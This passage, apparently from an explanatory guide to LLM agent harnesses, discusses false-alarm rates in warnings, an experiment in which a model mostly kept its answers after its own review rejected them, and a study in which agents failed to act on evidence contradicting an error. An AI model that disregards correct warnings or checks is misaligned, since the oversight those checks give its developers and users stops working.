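Frequent false alarms may also lead people to stop reading the warnings. If 2.5% of warnings are right, someone who investigates the first ten has a 78% chance of finding nothing. They might understandably skip the eleventh, even though it could be right. If 22% of warnings are right, the chance of ten false alarms in a row is about 9%.

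Agents ignore warnings too, though not necessarily for this reason. In Tanveer's experiment, the first model kept its answer in 15 of the 18 cases where its own review wrongly rejected a correct answer. The three answers it changed all became wrong, so ignoring the review protected its score. It also kept its answer after 9 of the 41 correct rejections. Each problem was separate, so the model can't have learned from a run of false alarms. But agents can also overlook evidence they need. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of the failed runs in one study contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

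One way to keep warnings useful is to attach each one to something the agent can inspect, as in the premortem for the database job. The harness can then record whether each warning was right. After a few hundred plans, the developer will know which kinds of warning are usually correct and can turn off the kinds that almost never are, except where a single missed fault would be disastrous.
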